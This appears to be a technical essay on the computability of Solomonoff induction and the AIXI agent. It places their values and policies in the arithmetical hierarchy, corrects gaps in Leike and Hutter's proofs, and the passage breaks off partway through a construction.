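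The quotient converges because some program prints x, so M(x) is never zero. Conditional M is therefore limit computable, and so is Mnorm, which is built from products and quotients of the same numbers. Normalising raises the plain probabilities from Σ⁰₁ to Δ⁰₂, but the conditional probabilities used for prediction were already Δ⁰₂. It also doesn't harm the predictions, because M(x0) + M(x1) is at most M(x). This makes Mnorm(x) at least M(x), so every computable measure keeps at least the share that M guarantees it. Mnorm can't be lower than Δ⁰₂, because a measure that can be approximated from one side is computable, and the adversarial sequence shows that Mnorm isn't.

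No program can approximate conditional M from below. Leike and Hutter credit Tom Sterkenburg with a short proof of this, which is essentially Putnam's construction with M as the target.

1. Suppose such a program exists. It can then confirm any true statement of the form "M gives a 0 after x probability above 1/2", though it can't refute a false one.
2. Starting from the empty string, search for a number m such that M gives another 0 probability above 1/2 after the string so far followed by m zeros. Try all values of m in parallel. When one succeeds, append m zeros and then a 1, and repeat.
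3. Every search succeeds. The string so far followed by zeros forever is a computable sequence, and on any such sequence M's probability for the next bit tends to 1. (M of the initial segments falls to a positive limit, as ξ(hₜ) did in the proof about AIXI, so the ratios of successive terms tend to 1.)
4. The resulting infinite sequence z is therefore computable as well, so M's probabilities for its bits must also tend to 1.
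5. Yet at each of the infinitely many 1s added in step 2, the probability is below 1/2. This is a contradiction.

No program can approximate conditional M from above either. When x is empty, conditional M is just M, and combining upper approximations of M with the lower ones from the parallel run would make M computable, which it is not.

An older, longer proof in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it, yet M's probabilities for the copies don't converge to 1. The other bits follow no computable rule, since otherwise M would learn the whole sequence. If conditional M were lower semicomputable, one could build a lower semicomputable predictor that uses M's probabilities for the first bit of each pair and assigns probability 1 to the copy. M is at least a fixed fraction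 of any such predictor, so the product of M's probabilities for the copies would be positive. Those probabilities would then have to converge to 1, which contradicts the choice of sequence.

### Asking whether a program prints forever

For the measure mixture, let Gₙ(x) be the probability that the output begins with x and continues for at least n more bits. A program can approximate Gₙ(x) from below, so a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any precision. As n grows, Gₙ(x) falls towards M̄(x). Therefore M̄(x) < q holds exactly when *there exist* an n and a fraction smaller than q such that, *for all* stages of the parallel run, the bound on Gₙ(x) stays at or below that fraction. This condition has the form ∃∀, so its negation, M̄(x) ≥ q, has the form ∀∃, which puts M̄ at Π⁰₂.

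Conditional M̄ is a quotient of two numbers that a program with a halting oracle can approximate from above. As both approximations fall, their quotient can rise or fall, so it converges but not necessarily from one side. This is the same problem with quotients as before, one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, so conditional M̄ is in Δ⁰₃. Conditional M̄norm is the same function because the normalising constant cancels.

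Leike and Hutter show that no ordinary program converges to M̄ by encoding a Π⁰₂ question in the machine. Let A be the set of numbers n for which the n-th program halts on every input. (Any Π⁰₂ set outside Δ⁰₂ would work.) The program pₙ first prints 1ⁿ⁺¹0, which is n + 1 ones and a zero. It then runs the n-th program on each input in turn and prints another 0 each time that program halts. So pₙ prints forever exactly when n is in A.

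Now take any universal machine U and build a new machine U′ with three rules:

- On the input 1ⁿ⁺¹0, run pₙ.
- On 00 followed by p, run p on U.
- On 01 followed by p, run p on U and flip every bit of the output.

U′ is universal, because it can run any program for U at a cost of two extra bits. The strings 1ⁿ⁺¹0 and 0ⁿ⁺¹1 are mirror images, so the last two rules together give them exactly the same probability. The first rule adds nothing to 0ⁿ⁺¹1, since every pₙ begins by printing a 1. Hence, for U′,

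M̄(1ⁿ⁺¹0) − M̄(0ⁿ⁺¹1) = 2⁻ⁿ⁻² if n is in A, and 0 if it is not.

If some program's guesses converged to M̄, a program could compare the guessed difference with 2⁻ⁿ⁻³ and would eventually settle on the right answer about n. A would then be Δ⁰₂, which it isn't. The proof also covers M̄norm, because dividing by M̄(empty string), which is below 1, only widens the gap. Since M̄norm is a measure, a program with a halting oracle that could approximate it from one side could also do so from the other. That would make M̄norm Δ⁰₂, which the proof rules out.

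Plain M escapes this argument. Every pₙ prints 1ⁿ⁺¹0 whether or not it later gets stuck, so it contributes 2⁻ⁿ⁻² to M in either case. Only a prior that takes this contribution back from programs that stop has to settle the question about A. (Hutter's iterative value W, which counts only histories that continue forever, rises in the hierarchy for a similar reason.)

### Does every universal machine have this problem?

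Leike and Hutter left open whether their lower bounds for M̄ and M̄norm hold for every universal machine. Research on random numbers had already answered this for M̄. M̄(empty string) is the probability that the machine prints forever. Becher and Grigorieff (2005), in *Random Reals and Possibly Infinite Computations. Part I*, proved that this probability is random relative to the halting problem, so even a program with a halting oracle can't compute its digits. By the limit lemma, such a program can compute any limit computable number, so M̄ is not limit computable for any universal machine. Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2016), in *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour*, added a converse: every number between 0 and 1 that is random relative to the halting problem, and that a program with a halting oracle can approximate from above, is the probability of infinite output for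 some universal machine.

A direct proof is shorter, because it doesn't need full randomness. Some input of dₙ bits makes the universal machine run pₙ. If M̄(empty string) were limit computable, a program with a halting oracle could find an L so large that G_L(empty string) exceeds M̄(empty string) by less than 2^(−dₙ). If pₙ stopped after printing at least L bits, every input that begins with those dₙ bits would count towards G_L but not towards M̄, and the excess would be at least 2^(−dₙ). So if pₙ prints L bits, it prints forever. The program can use the oracle to check whether pₙ prints L bits, so it could decide A.

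This proof assumes, as Barmpalias and colleagues do, that a universal machine can imitate any other machine after reading some fixed prefix. They point out that under a weaker definition, which requires only near-minimal program lengths, a universal machine's halting probability can be a rational number.

The randomness theorems do not cover M̄norm, whose value at the empty string is 1 by definition. Other values can also be simple. For example, M̄norm(0) is exactly 1/2 if the machine runs every program either as it stands or with its output flipped, with equal probability. A refinement of the direct proof still works. Suppose M̄norm were limit computable. A program with a halting oracle could then choose, for each n, a string xₙ of n + 2 bits that does not extend any earlier choice and has M̄norm(xₙ) < 2 · 2⁻ⁿ⁻². Such a string exists because the earlier choices rule out fewer than half of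 the candidates, and the probabilities of the rest sum to at most 1.

Let N be a machine that copies its input to its output forever, unless the input begins with some xₙ for which n is not in A, in which case N eventually stops. The condition that n is not in A is Σ⁰₂, and Barmpalias and colleagues show how to build an ordinary machine that stops under exactly such a condition. Let d be the length of the prefix after which the universal machine imitates N. If n is not in A and, on every input that begins with xₙ, N copies at least L bits past xₙ before it stops, then G_L(xₙ) exceeds M̄(xₙ) by at least 2⁻ᵈ · 2⁻ⁿ⁻². Dividing by M̄norm(xₙ) shows that G_L(xₙ)/M̄norm(xₙ) exceeds M̄(empty string) by more than 2⁻ᵈ⁻¹.

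Because that margin is the same for every n, a program can store one fraction r that exceeds M̄(empty string) by less than the margin. Given n, the program uses the oracle to find an L with G_L(xₙ)/M̄norm(xₙ) < r, then checks whether N copies L bits past xₙ on every input that begins with xₙ. The check succeeds exactly when n is in A, so the program would decide A, which is impossible. The negative entries in the last two rows of the table therefore hold for every machine that is universal in the prefix sense.

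### A mixture that programs can approach

Cole Wyeth's August 2026 post *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, which describes joint work with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter, gives an algorithm that converges to a universal prior made only of proper probability measures, a weighted sum of all the computable ones. Mnorm is also a measure, but it still draws on programs that stop. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) studied such a sum, D. According to Wyeth's post, Hutter and Muchnik conjectured that D is not limit computable.

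Since no program can list exactly the programs that compute measures, Wyeth's algorithm turns every program T into a computable measure, and leaves T's measure unchanged if T already computes one. It treats T's outputs as a series of claims, each of which puts the probability of some string within some interval. For its t-th approximation, the algorithm goes through the claims in a fixed order and gives T a limited number of steps, which grows with t, to output each one. It stops at the first claim that doesn't appear in time or is inconsistent with the earlier ones. It then picks one measure that satisfies the accepted claims, giving as much probability as possible to the strings that come first alphabetically.

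If T computes a measure, the algorithm eventually accepts every claim, and the guesses converge to that measure. Otherwise the list of accepted claims stops growing, and the guesses converge to a measure that satisfies this finite list. That measure is computable because a program could store the list. No program can decide in general which case applies to T, so the conversion works only in the limit. The algorithm goes through the claims in a fixed order because, if it skipped a claim that never appeared and went on to later ones, it might accept infinitely many claims from a faulty program, and the result might not be computable.

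The last step is to add up the converted measures with positive weights that sum to 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The sum is limit computable because, for any precision, all but finitely many terms can be ignored.

This is consistent with the negative result about M̄, because Wyeth's algorithm repairs the failing programs, whereas M̄ drops them. Consider pₙ again, and let T go through the strings, shortest first, and output whether pₙ's output begins with each one. If pₙ prints forever, T computes the measure that puts all its probability on 1ⁿ⁺¹000…. If pₙ gets stuck, T never outputs answers for longer strings, and the alphabetical rule fills the rest of the sequence with zeros, which gives the same measure. T's contribution to D therefore doesn't depend on whether n is in A.

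The repair makes the weights somewhat arbitrary, because each faulty program adds its weight to whatever computable measure the repair produces. Wyeth's D is therefore one mixture among many. Hutter and Muchnik used particular weights and then renormalised. Wyeth expects a modified algorithm to handle their version but has not checked the details.

D is at the same level as Mnorm. It is limit computable, and the adversarial sequence again rules out any lower level, because D is a measure that gives every computable measure a fixed share. Its predictions are limit computable, as M's are. Since prediction uses only the conditional probabilities, Wyeth argues that M's lower position in the table may not be much of an advantage. Wyeth also suggests basing AIXI on D, which would remove sequences that end.

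D and M differ in what they can learn. Hutter and Muchnik proved that their version of D converges to the true probabilities on every sequence that passes all computable tests of randomness for the true measure, whereas M fails on at least one such sequence for some universal machines. But Wyeth notes that D does not give M a fixed share, and that M predicts better than D on some infinite sequences.

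## How far up the hierarchy do AIXI's values and policies lie at most?

AIXI turns its predictions into actions in two stages. It works out how much reward each action can lead to, and then it takes the action that leads to the most. The first stage adds nothing to the level of the predictions: the optimal value V∗ is limit computable, just as M's conditional probabilities are. The second stage can add a level, because finding the largest of several numbers involves recognising ties. Leike and Hutter proved these upper bounds:

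| Agent | Optimal value V∗ | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
| AINU | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| AIXI | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |

The bounds for AINU also apply to AIXI, whatever the universal machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that they hold for any lower semicomputable weights in ξ, not just those that come from program lengths.

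### The value as a quotient

Let h be a history whose next step is step t, and write ν(h) for the probability that ν produces the percepts in h if the agent takes the actions in h. A search that looks ahead as far as step m computes

Nₘ(h) = maxₐ Σₑ [γ(t) · r · ν(hae) + Nₘ(hae)]

where r is the reward in e, and Nₘ is 0 for histories that already include step m. This is the recursion for V without the divisions. (Leike and Hutter write the search as one long string of maxima and sums. Read literally, their formula counts an early reward once for every way the history could continue, which the recursion avoids.) As m grows, Nₘ(h) approaches a limit N(h), and

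V∗(ν, h) = N(h) / (Γₜ · ν(h))

A program can approximate the numerator N(h) from below, using rising lower bounds on the discount weights and the probabilities. Since no reward is negative, better bounds never lower the products and sums, and the maximum of finitely many rising numbers also rises. Looking one step further ahead adds only nonnegative terms. So if the program searches to depth s at stage s, using the bounds it has by then, its outputs rise towards N(h).

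The environment from Wyeth and Hutter's example shows the effect of search depth. Action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but half the time ends the environment before paying, and γ(t) is 2⁻ᵗ. A search of depth 1 values both actions at 0.5. Depth 2 gives 0.75 for starting with action 1 and 0.625 for starting with action 2, and depth 3 gives 0.875 and 0.6875. As depth increases, the values approach 1 and 0.75.

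The denominator is a product of two lower semicomputable numbers, so a program can approximate it from below as well. The quotient of the two approximations converges to V∗(ν, h), so V∗ is limit computable (Leike and Hutter, Lemma 16). The denominator is zero if no future reward counts or if h is impossible in ν. A program can handle both cases by outputting 0 while its lower bound on the denominator is 0. For AIXI, only the first case can occur, because ξ gives every history a positive probability.

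Like M's predictions, V∗ is approximated by a quotient of two rising numbers, which can itself rise or fall, so V∗ is not lower semicomputable in general. At the start, however, there is no history to divide by, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can then approximate the optimal value from below, if one leaves out the constant Γ₁. They add that updating on observations often destroys this property.

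They also point out that negative rewards can destroy lower semicomputability, because a better lower bound on the probability of a loss lowers the total. The Δ⁰₂ bound still holds. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, rewards after step m change the numerator by at most Γₘ₊₁, which shrinks to zero as m grows. A program with a halting oracle can find an m that makes this change as small as required and then compute Nₘ(h) to any required precision. Anything such a program can compute to any precision is limit computable.

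### Why an exact choice costs another level

Suppose the agent must choose between actions a and b after history h. Their values have the same denominator, so the agent only has to compare the numerators N(ha) and N(hb), where N(ha) is the sum in the recursion for action a alone. Both numerators are lower semicomputable, but comparing them is no easier than comparing any two limit computable values. Whether a is strictly better than b is a Σ⁰₂ question, and whether their values are equal is a Π⁰₂ question.

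The table below shows how a program's lower bounds might develop in two cases. The denominator is 1, so the numerators are also the values. In one case, a is worth 0.6 and b is worth 0.5. In the other, both are worth 0.5.

| Stage | a (clear gap) | b (clear gap) | Leader | a (exact tie) | b (exact tie) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 | a | 0.250 | 0 | a |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.375 | b | 0.250 | 0.375 | b |
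| 3 | 0.438 | 0.375 | a | 0.438 | 0.375 | a |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.469 | b | 0.438 | 0.469 | b |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.469 | a | 0.484 | 0.469 | a |
| 6 | 0.550 | 0.492 | a | 0.484 | 0.492 | b |
| 7 | 0.590 | 0.492 | a | 0.496 | 0.492 | a |
| 8 | 0.590 | 0.498 | a | 0.496 | 0.498 | b |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.500 | a | 0.500 | 0.500 | none |

With a clear gap, action a leads from stage 5 onwards. No program can determine at stage 5 that this lead is final, since b's bound might still rise, but the guess no longer changes. With an exact tie, the leader changes at every stage, so a program that always outputs the current leader never settles on either action, although both are optimal.

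The constant switching loses almost no reward, since the two actions are equally good. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses this fact to define an "optimizer", a program that can stop at any time and act. The longer it runs before acting, the closer the value of its chosen action comes to the best possible, even if the choice "oscillates infinitely often". Such a program exists for every lower semicomputable environment with a finite horizon. But its choices may have no limit, so it need not define a single limit computable policy. If we fix the running time in advance, we get an ordinary computable policy, which can't be ε-optimal for AIXI when ε is small enough.

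To get an exactly optimal policy, we can put the actions in a fixed order of preference. We start with the first and go through the rest in order, switching only when an action is strictly better than the current one. This selects the action with the highest value, or the first of them in the order if several tie. Each comparison is a Σ⁰₂ question, so a program with an oracle for Σ⁰₂ questions can carry out the procedure. By Post's theorem, the policy is Δ⁰₃.

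Leike and Hutter prove the same result with a formula in their Theorem 17. The policy takes action a if a is strictly better than every action before it in the order and at least as good as every action after it. The first condition is Σ⁰₂ and the second is Π⁰₂, and a conjunction of the two is always Δ⁰₃. By the same theorem, whenever the optimal value is Δ⁰ₙ, some optimal policy is Δ⁰ₙ₊₁.

Exact AIXI lies near the bottom of Δ⁰₃. A typical Δ⁰₃ problem may require any number of Σ⁰₂ questions, but an agent with two actions needs only one per decision, and an agent with ten actions needs nine. The procedure also detects when two actions tie, which the agent doesn't need to know because either action would then be equally good. The upper bound doesn't rule out a better procedure that avoids the Σ⁰₂ question.

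### Tolerating a small loss

If the agent may take an action slightly worse than the best, it no longer has to recognise ties. The program can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by more than a fixed margin.

With a margin of 0.05, the program in the table starts with a. At stage 2 it switches to b, which is ahead by 0.125, and at stage 3 it returns to a, which is ahead by about 0.063. At stage 4, b leads by only 0.031, so the program stays with a. It never switches again in either case. The exact tie no longer matters because the lead shrinks as it alternates between a and b.

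This works for any estimates that converge, including estimates of V∗ that move up and down. After some stage, every estimate stays within a quarter of the margin of its final value. From then on, the program switches only to an action whose true value is higher than the old one's by more than half the margin. Values lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.05 there can be at most 40 more switches. The action the program settles on is worth at most 0.05 less than the best one, since otherwise the best one's estimate would eventually lead by enough to cause another switch.

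Leike and Hutter state in Theorem 20 that if the optimal value is Δ⁰ₙ, some ε-optimal policy is also Δ⁰ₙ, so for AIXI the policy is limit computable. Their proof uses a grid instead of a margin. It matches each action with a grid point less than ε/2 from the action's value, and the policy takes the action with the highest grid point. The proof assumes that a program's guesses about which grid points are close enough will settle. But if a value is exactly ε/2 from a grid point, its estimates may keep falling on both sides of that cutoff, so the guesses may never settle, as with ties. This gap comes from the mismatch between the two definitions of limit computability described in the first section.

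Either the margin rule or a halting oracle repairs this step. After each estimate of a value, a program with the oracle can check whether any later estimate will differ from it by more than, say, ε/8. If none will, the program has the value to within ε/8. It does this for every action and takes the one with the highest estimate. A program with a halting oracle can therefore compute the resulting policy, so by the limit lemma an ordinary program's guesses can settle on it.

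### Small losses at every step

The proof of Theorem 20 has another gap. An ε-optimal policy must come within ε of the best possible value when the agent follows it from then on. The proof, like the margin rule, limits only the loss from a single choice, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

The difference can be very large. Let γ(t) be 0.99ᵗ, so that each step carries 1% of the remaining weight, and give the agent two buttons, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. Pressing the second button once and playing perfectly from then on lowers the value by 0.01. A rule that allows a loss of 0.01 per choice therefore allows the agent to press the second button forever, which gives it a value of 0 instead of 1.

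To see how losses add up in general, let δₖ be the most that the policy can lose by its choice at step k. Applying the recursion for V repeatedly shows that after a history whose next step is t, the total loss is at most

δₜ + (Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ) · δₜ₊₁ + (Γₜ₊₂/Γₜ) · δₜ₊₂ + …

Later losses count for less because less of the discount weight remains. If the environment might stop, they count for less still.

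If every δₖ is the same number δ, the total depends on the discount function. It is at most 2δ when γ(t) is 2⁻ᵗ, and at most 100δ when γ(t) is 0.99ᵗ. For γ(t) = 1/(t(t+1)), no constant tolerance is enough. Γₜ is then 1/t, so step t has a share 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight. This share eventually falls below any fixed δ > 0, and from then on the agent may press the useless button at every step.

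The repair is to tolerate less at later steps. Let the tolerance at step k be ε · 2^(−k−1). The ratios Γₖ/Γₜ are never more than 1, so the total loss is at most

ε · (2^(−t−1) + 2^(−t−2) + …) = ε · 2⁻ᵗ

This is at most ε/2, since t is at least 1. The program can determine k from the length of the history, so the policy is still limit computable and Theorem 20 holds after all. With ε = 0.01, the tolerance is 0.0025 at the first step and decreases afterwards, so the agent never settles on the useless button in the example above.

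Leike and Hutter remark that ε can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate and the policy remains limit computable. The same repair works in this case. If the policy must be within ε(t) of the best value at step t, the program sets its tolerance at step k to the smallest of ε(1), …, ε(k), multiplied by 2^(−k−1).

This still does not produce an exactly optimal policy. To do so, the tolerance after each history h would have to be smaller than the gap in value between the optimal actions and the next best one. The margin rule would then always settle on an optimal action, even when several were tied. So if some limit computable function gave a positive lower bound on these gaps for every history, exact AIXI would be limit computable too. Ties are a problem only because, at any stage of the computation, an exact tie can't be distinguished from a gap too small to detect so far.

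### A known environment that never stops

AIMU is one level easier in every column because its environment μ is a measure, which makes the probabilities in μ computable. The only remaining obstacle is the infinite future, and discounting removes it. Leike and Hutter define the effective horizon H_t(ε) as the smallest number of steps H for which Γ_{t+H}/Γ_t is at most ε. Rewards beyond this horizon can change the value at step t by at most ε, so a program can ignore them.

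Suppose γ(t) is 2⁻ᵗ and ε is 0.1. Then the share of the weight beyond the next H steps is 2⁻ᴴ. Leike and Hutter cut the search off at the horizon for ε/2, or 0.05. Four steps leave 1/16, or 0.0625, which is too much, but five leave 1/32, or about 0.031, so the program can stop planning after five steps. With two actions and four possible percepts, it searches 8⁵, or 32,768, possible futures.

An agent that replans at every step can make a small error each time, so here too the losses add up. Each choice loses at most 1/32, and the total loss is at most 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16. This is below 0.1, which leaves room for rounding errors in the probabilities.

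For γ(t) = 0.99ᵗ, the horizon for 0.05 is 299 steps. If the agent replans at every step, however, it needs a horizon of 688 steps to keep the total loss below 0.1. For γ(t) = 1/(t(t+1)), the horizon for 0.05 at step t is 19t steps, so an agent at step 100 has to look 1,900 steps ahead. The search soon becomes far too large to run, but a program can carry it out in principle, so ε-optimal AIMU is computable.

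This result has two conditions that are easy to miss:

- Leike and Hutter assume that γ is computable, but the program also needs to compute the totals Γₜ, and a sum of infinitely many computable terms can be incomputable. For example, let γ(t) be the amount by which the running total for the sum of 2⁻ᵉ over halting programs grows at step t. Each γ(t) is computable, but Γ₁ is not. The usual discount functions have computable totals.
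- The program has to divide by μ(h). If h is impossible in μ, the program may wait forever for a positive lower bound on μ(h), because it can't tell zero from a very small number. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, meet the same difficulty when they sample from conditional probabilities. Such histories never occur in μ, and the difficulty disappears if a program can compute the conditional probabilities directly.

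Exact AIMU is Δ⁰₂, one level above its value, as Theorem 17 predicts. A program can find an optimal action in the limit, even when actions tie. It starts with any action and switches whenever it confirms that another is strictly better. Each confirmation is final because the values are computable to any chosen precision. Every switch leads to a strictly better action, so with ten actions there can be at most nine switches. If the current action ties with another for best, the program never switches again, but the current action is already optimal. This method doesn't work for AIXI, because an action that appears strictly better at one stage may no longer appear so at the next.

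### Why the same cut-off does not make AIXI computable

AIXI can use the same effective horizon, so with γ(t) = 2⁻ᵗ and ε = 0.1 it can ignore everything beyond the next five steps. But to plan those steps, it needs the probabilities that ξ assigns to the next five percepts, and no program can compute these to a precision fixed in advance.

The difficulty already appears when the agent's lifetime is a single step. Suppose an action can lead to a reward of 1 or 0, and the program's lower bounds on the probabilities of these rewards are 0.3 and 0.2 so far. Half of the probability is still unassigned, so the action's value lies between 0.3 and 0.8.

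If the environment is a measure, the unassigned half shrinks towards zero as the program runs, and the program can stop once the range of possible values is narrow enough.

Under ξ, part of the unassigned half may belong to programs that will never produce a percept. If all of it does, the true value is 0.3, and the estimate is already correct. But the range stays at 0.3 to 0.8 forever, because the estimating program cannot rule out that one of those programs will still produce a reward. It therefore cannot confirm its estimate or determine when to stop and act.

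Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper shows that, under the recursive value V, the upper bounds are the same for agents with a fixed lifetime as for agents with an infinite discounted future. Under Hutter's older value W, an infinite future raises the upper bounds by one level.

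## Could AIXI turn out to be easier than these upper bounds?

An upper bound shows that one method works but doesn't rule out an easier one. To rule that out, Leike and Hutter design environments in which choosing the right action amounts to answering a question of known difficulty. Anyone who knew an optimal policy's actions in such an environment would also know the answers, so computing the policy must be at least as hard as answering the question.

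### A tie that depends on infinitely many checks

By Theorem 24 of Leike and Hutter, there is a lower semicomputable environment ν for which AINU is Π⁰₂-hard. The proof works for any Π⁰₂ set. Here we use the set of all n for which the n-th program halts on every input. The agent has two actions, α and β, and the environment works as follows:

1. At each step it tosses a fair coin and shows a 1 for heads or a 0 for tails, with reward 0. This phase ends at the first 0. The number of 1s before it is n.
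2. The environment draws a number i, which the agent never sees, with probability 2^(−i−1) for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. If the agent now takes β, it gets reward 1 at every later step. If it takes α, the environment runs the n-th program on input i. Once that run halts, the agent gets reward 1 at every later step. If the run never halts, no further percept arrives.

Only the action right after the first 0 affects the rewards. Action β is worth 1, and action α is worth the sum of 2^(−i−1) over all inputs i on which the n-th program halts. If the program fails to halt only on input 3, α is worth 15/16. If it fails to halt only on input 30, α falls short of 1 by less than a billionth. The two actions have equal value exactly when the program halts on every input.

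If the agent always takes α in a tie, it takes α after n ones and a zero exactly when n is in the set. If such a policy were limit computable, the set would be too, which is impossible because the set is Π⁰₂-complete.

The result depends on the rule for ties. Leike and Hutter fix the rule that α wins ties at the start of their proof, although they say when defining AIXI that the choice "is irrelevant and can be arbitrary". It matters in this environment because action β is always optimal, so a one-line program that always takes β computes an optimal policy. If we judge an agent by its easiest optimal policy, as we must for the upper bounds, this AINU is computable. Theorem 24 therefore shows that a particular way of breaking ties can be hard, which is a weaker claim than that acting optimally is hard.

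### A gap too large for ε to cover

Theorem 25 avoids ties and applies to AIXI itself. For some universal machine and some ε > 0, every ε-optimal policy is Σ⁰₁-hard.

The proof again uses an environment ν in which the agent faces a choice after n ones and a zero. Until then, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as the universal mixture ξ. After that, action α gives a certain reward of 1/2 at every step. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every step if the n-th program halts; otherwise, the environment stops without giving any reward.

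Leike and Hutter then define a new mixture:

ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ

Their Lemma 10 shows that a universal mixture stays universal when any lower semicomputable environment is added to it, as long as the old mixture keeps a positive rational weight and the weights sum to at most 1. So ξ′ is also a universal mixture, and an optimal policy for ξ′ is AIXI for some universal machine.

Since ν copies ξ up to the choice, nothing the agent has seen by then favours one over the other, and their weights stay in the ratio 4 to 1. The weights ½ and ⅛ add up to only ⅝, so after updating they are 4/5 for ν and 1/5 for ξ. We know nothing about what ξ predicts after either action, except that its contribution to the value lies between 0 and 1/5. That is enough:

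| | Value of α | Value of β | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The n-th program halts | at most 2/5 + 1/5 = 3/5 | at least 4/5 | β |
| The n-th program never halts | at least 2/5 | at most 1/5 | α |

The better action has a value at least 1/5 higher in both cases. Leike and Hutter state a gap of 1/8 because they use the weights ½ and ⅛ without dividing by ⅝. Both figures exceed their chosen ε of 1/9, so the theorem still holds, and the corrected figure extends it to any ε up to 1/5. A policy that takes the worse action here cannot make up the loss later. Every ε-optimal policy therefore takes β exactly when the n-th program halts.

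A larger weight on ν widens the gap. If its updated weight is w, the same calculation gives a gap of at least 3w/2 − 1, which is 0.485 for w = 0.99. So for any ε below 1/2, there is a universal machine for which every ε-optimal policy solves the halting problem.

For these machines, the Δ⁰₂ upper bound for ε-optimal AIXI cannot be lowered, because the halting problem is not Δ⁰₁ and any policy that is Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ is also Δ⁰₁.

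### How much depends on the machine

The published lower bounds, together with the result for small ε proved earlier, differ a good deal in scope:

| Result | Where it holds | Depends on tie-breaking? |
|---|---|---|
| No optimal policy is computable (Theorem 23) | AIXI, every universal machine | No |
| No computable policy is ε-optimal if ε is small enough | AIXI, every universal machine | No |
| Every ε-optimal policy solves the halting problem (Theorem 25) | AIXI, a machine built for the proof | No |
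| The optimal policy answers a Π⁰₂-complete question (Theorem 24) | AINU, a single environment that isn't universal | Yes |

It is hard to dismiss the third row as a trick with a strange machine. The choice of machine matters little for sequence prediction, where changing it changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. But Leike argues in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI can have no such invariance theorem, because a bad choice of machine can ruin its behaviour completely. Leike calls the machines behind several such bad priors "unnatural", but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, and found that the stationary distribution this approach needs doesn't exist.

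Another idea, which Leike takes from Hutter's 2005 book, is to require a short translation program between the chosen machine and some reference machine, perhaps in both directions. This wouldn't exclude the machine in Theorem 25, which can run any program for the old machine with about three extra bits because the old mixture keeps a weight of ⅛. A translation program in the other direction only has to describe ν and the mixing rule, and both descriptions are short. As Leike points out, the requirement also just moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

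### The claim that AIXI is not limit computable

The abstracts of both papers by Leike and Hutter state that AIXI is not limit computable, but the table in their 2017 paper doesn't support this. For exactly optimal AIXI under the recursive value V, the table gives an upper bound of Δ⁰₃ and a lower bound of Σ⁰₁-hardness. The halting problem is also Σ⁰₁-hard, yet it is limit computable, so a Σ⁰₁-hard policy could still be limit computable (Δ⁰₂).

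Theorem 24 doesn't give a lower bound for AIXI. Its environment gives probability 0 to many possible percepts, such as a reward of 1 at the first step, so it can't be a universal mixture. Upper bounds for AINU carry over to AIXI, but lower bounds for a particular AINU do not.

The claim had more support when it first appeared. In the 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter gave two reasons for it: the difficulty of recognising ties, and Hutter's iterative value W, which was then the default. For W, they had a theorem that rules out limit computability for some universal machine. The 2017 paper restated everything for V, which left only ties as a reason, but the claim stayed in the abstract.

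Leike's thesis has the same table and proofs. In it, he writes that AIXI is not limit computable "by default", since ties are difficult to recognise. But an optimal agent doesn't need to recognise ties, so this doesn't rule out a cleverer procedure.

Later writers have mostly avoided the question. Wyeth and Hutter cite the result only for its limit computable approximations to AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes only the weaker claim that AIXI is not computable, which Theorem 23 proves for every machine. A tutorial, *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), states that it is "still possible to limit-compute and approximate AIXI", which is nearly the opposite of how the result is usually summarized. The tutorial's statement is correct for ε-optimal policies, but for exactly optimal ones it depends on ties.

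### How often actions would have to tie

If, for some universal machine, only finitely many histories leave two or more actions tied for the highest value, then AIXI for that machine is limit computable. A program can store an optimal action for each of these histories in a table. After any other history, one action is strictly better than the rest, so a program that picks the action with the highest current value estimate eventually settles on it.

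Limit computability requires only that a suitable program exists, so it doesn't matter that we don't know how to find the entries in the table.

With two actions, exact AIXI is in Δ⁰₂ even if it has infinitely many ties, provided a program can recognise them in the limit. The program guesses α while it thinks the actions tie, and otherwise guesses the action that currently looks better. So exact AIXI can be outside Δ⁰₂ only if it has infinitely many ties and no program can recognise them in the limit.

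In 2017, Leike and Hutter listed as open questions whether there is a universal mixture for which ties occur infinitely often, and whether there is one for which they occur only finitely often. They ask both about *iterative* AIXI, the version that uses W, where the answers could change the bounds. The questions also matter for V because, by the argument above, the usual headline result depends on the answer to the second.

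The first question has a simple answer for both V and W. Let ξ be any universal mixture for an agent with two actions, α and β, and let ξˢ be a copy of ξ in which the actions swap roles only at the step right after the first 0 observation. If the agent takes α there, ξˢ continues as ξ would after β, and vice versa. The average ½ξ + ½ξˢ is a universal mixture by Lemma 10. Under this average, after n ones and a zero, either action leads to an equal mix of what ξ predicts after α and what it predicts after β, so the actions tie for every n.

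### A machine for which the claim is true

This symmetry also makes it possible to prove the headline claim for some universal machines. The proof below does not come from Leike and Hutter, but it uses mostly their parts. Define

ξ′ = ¼ξ + ¼ξˢ + ½ν

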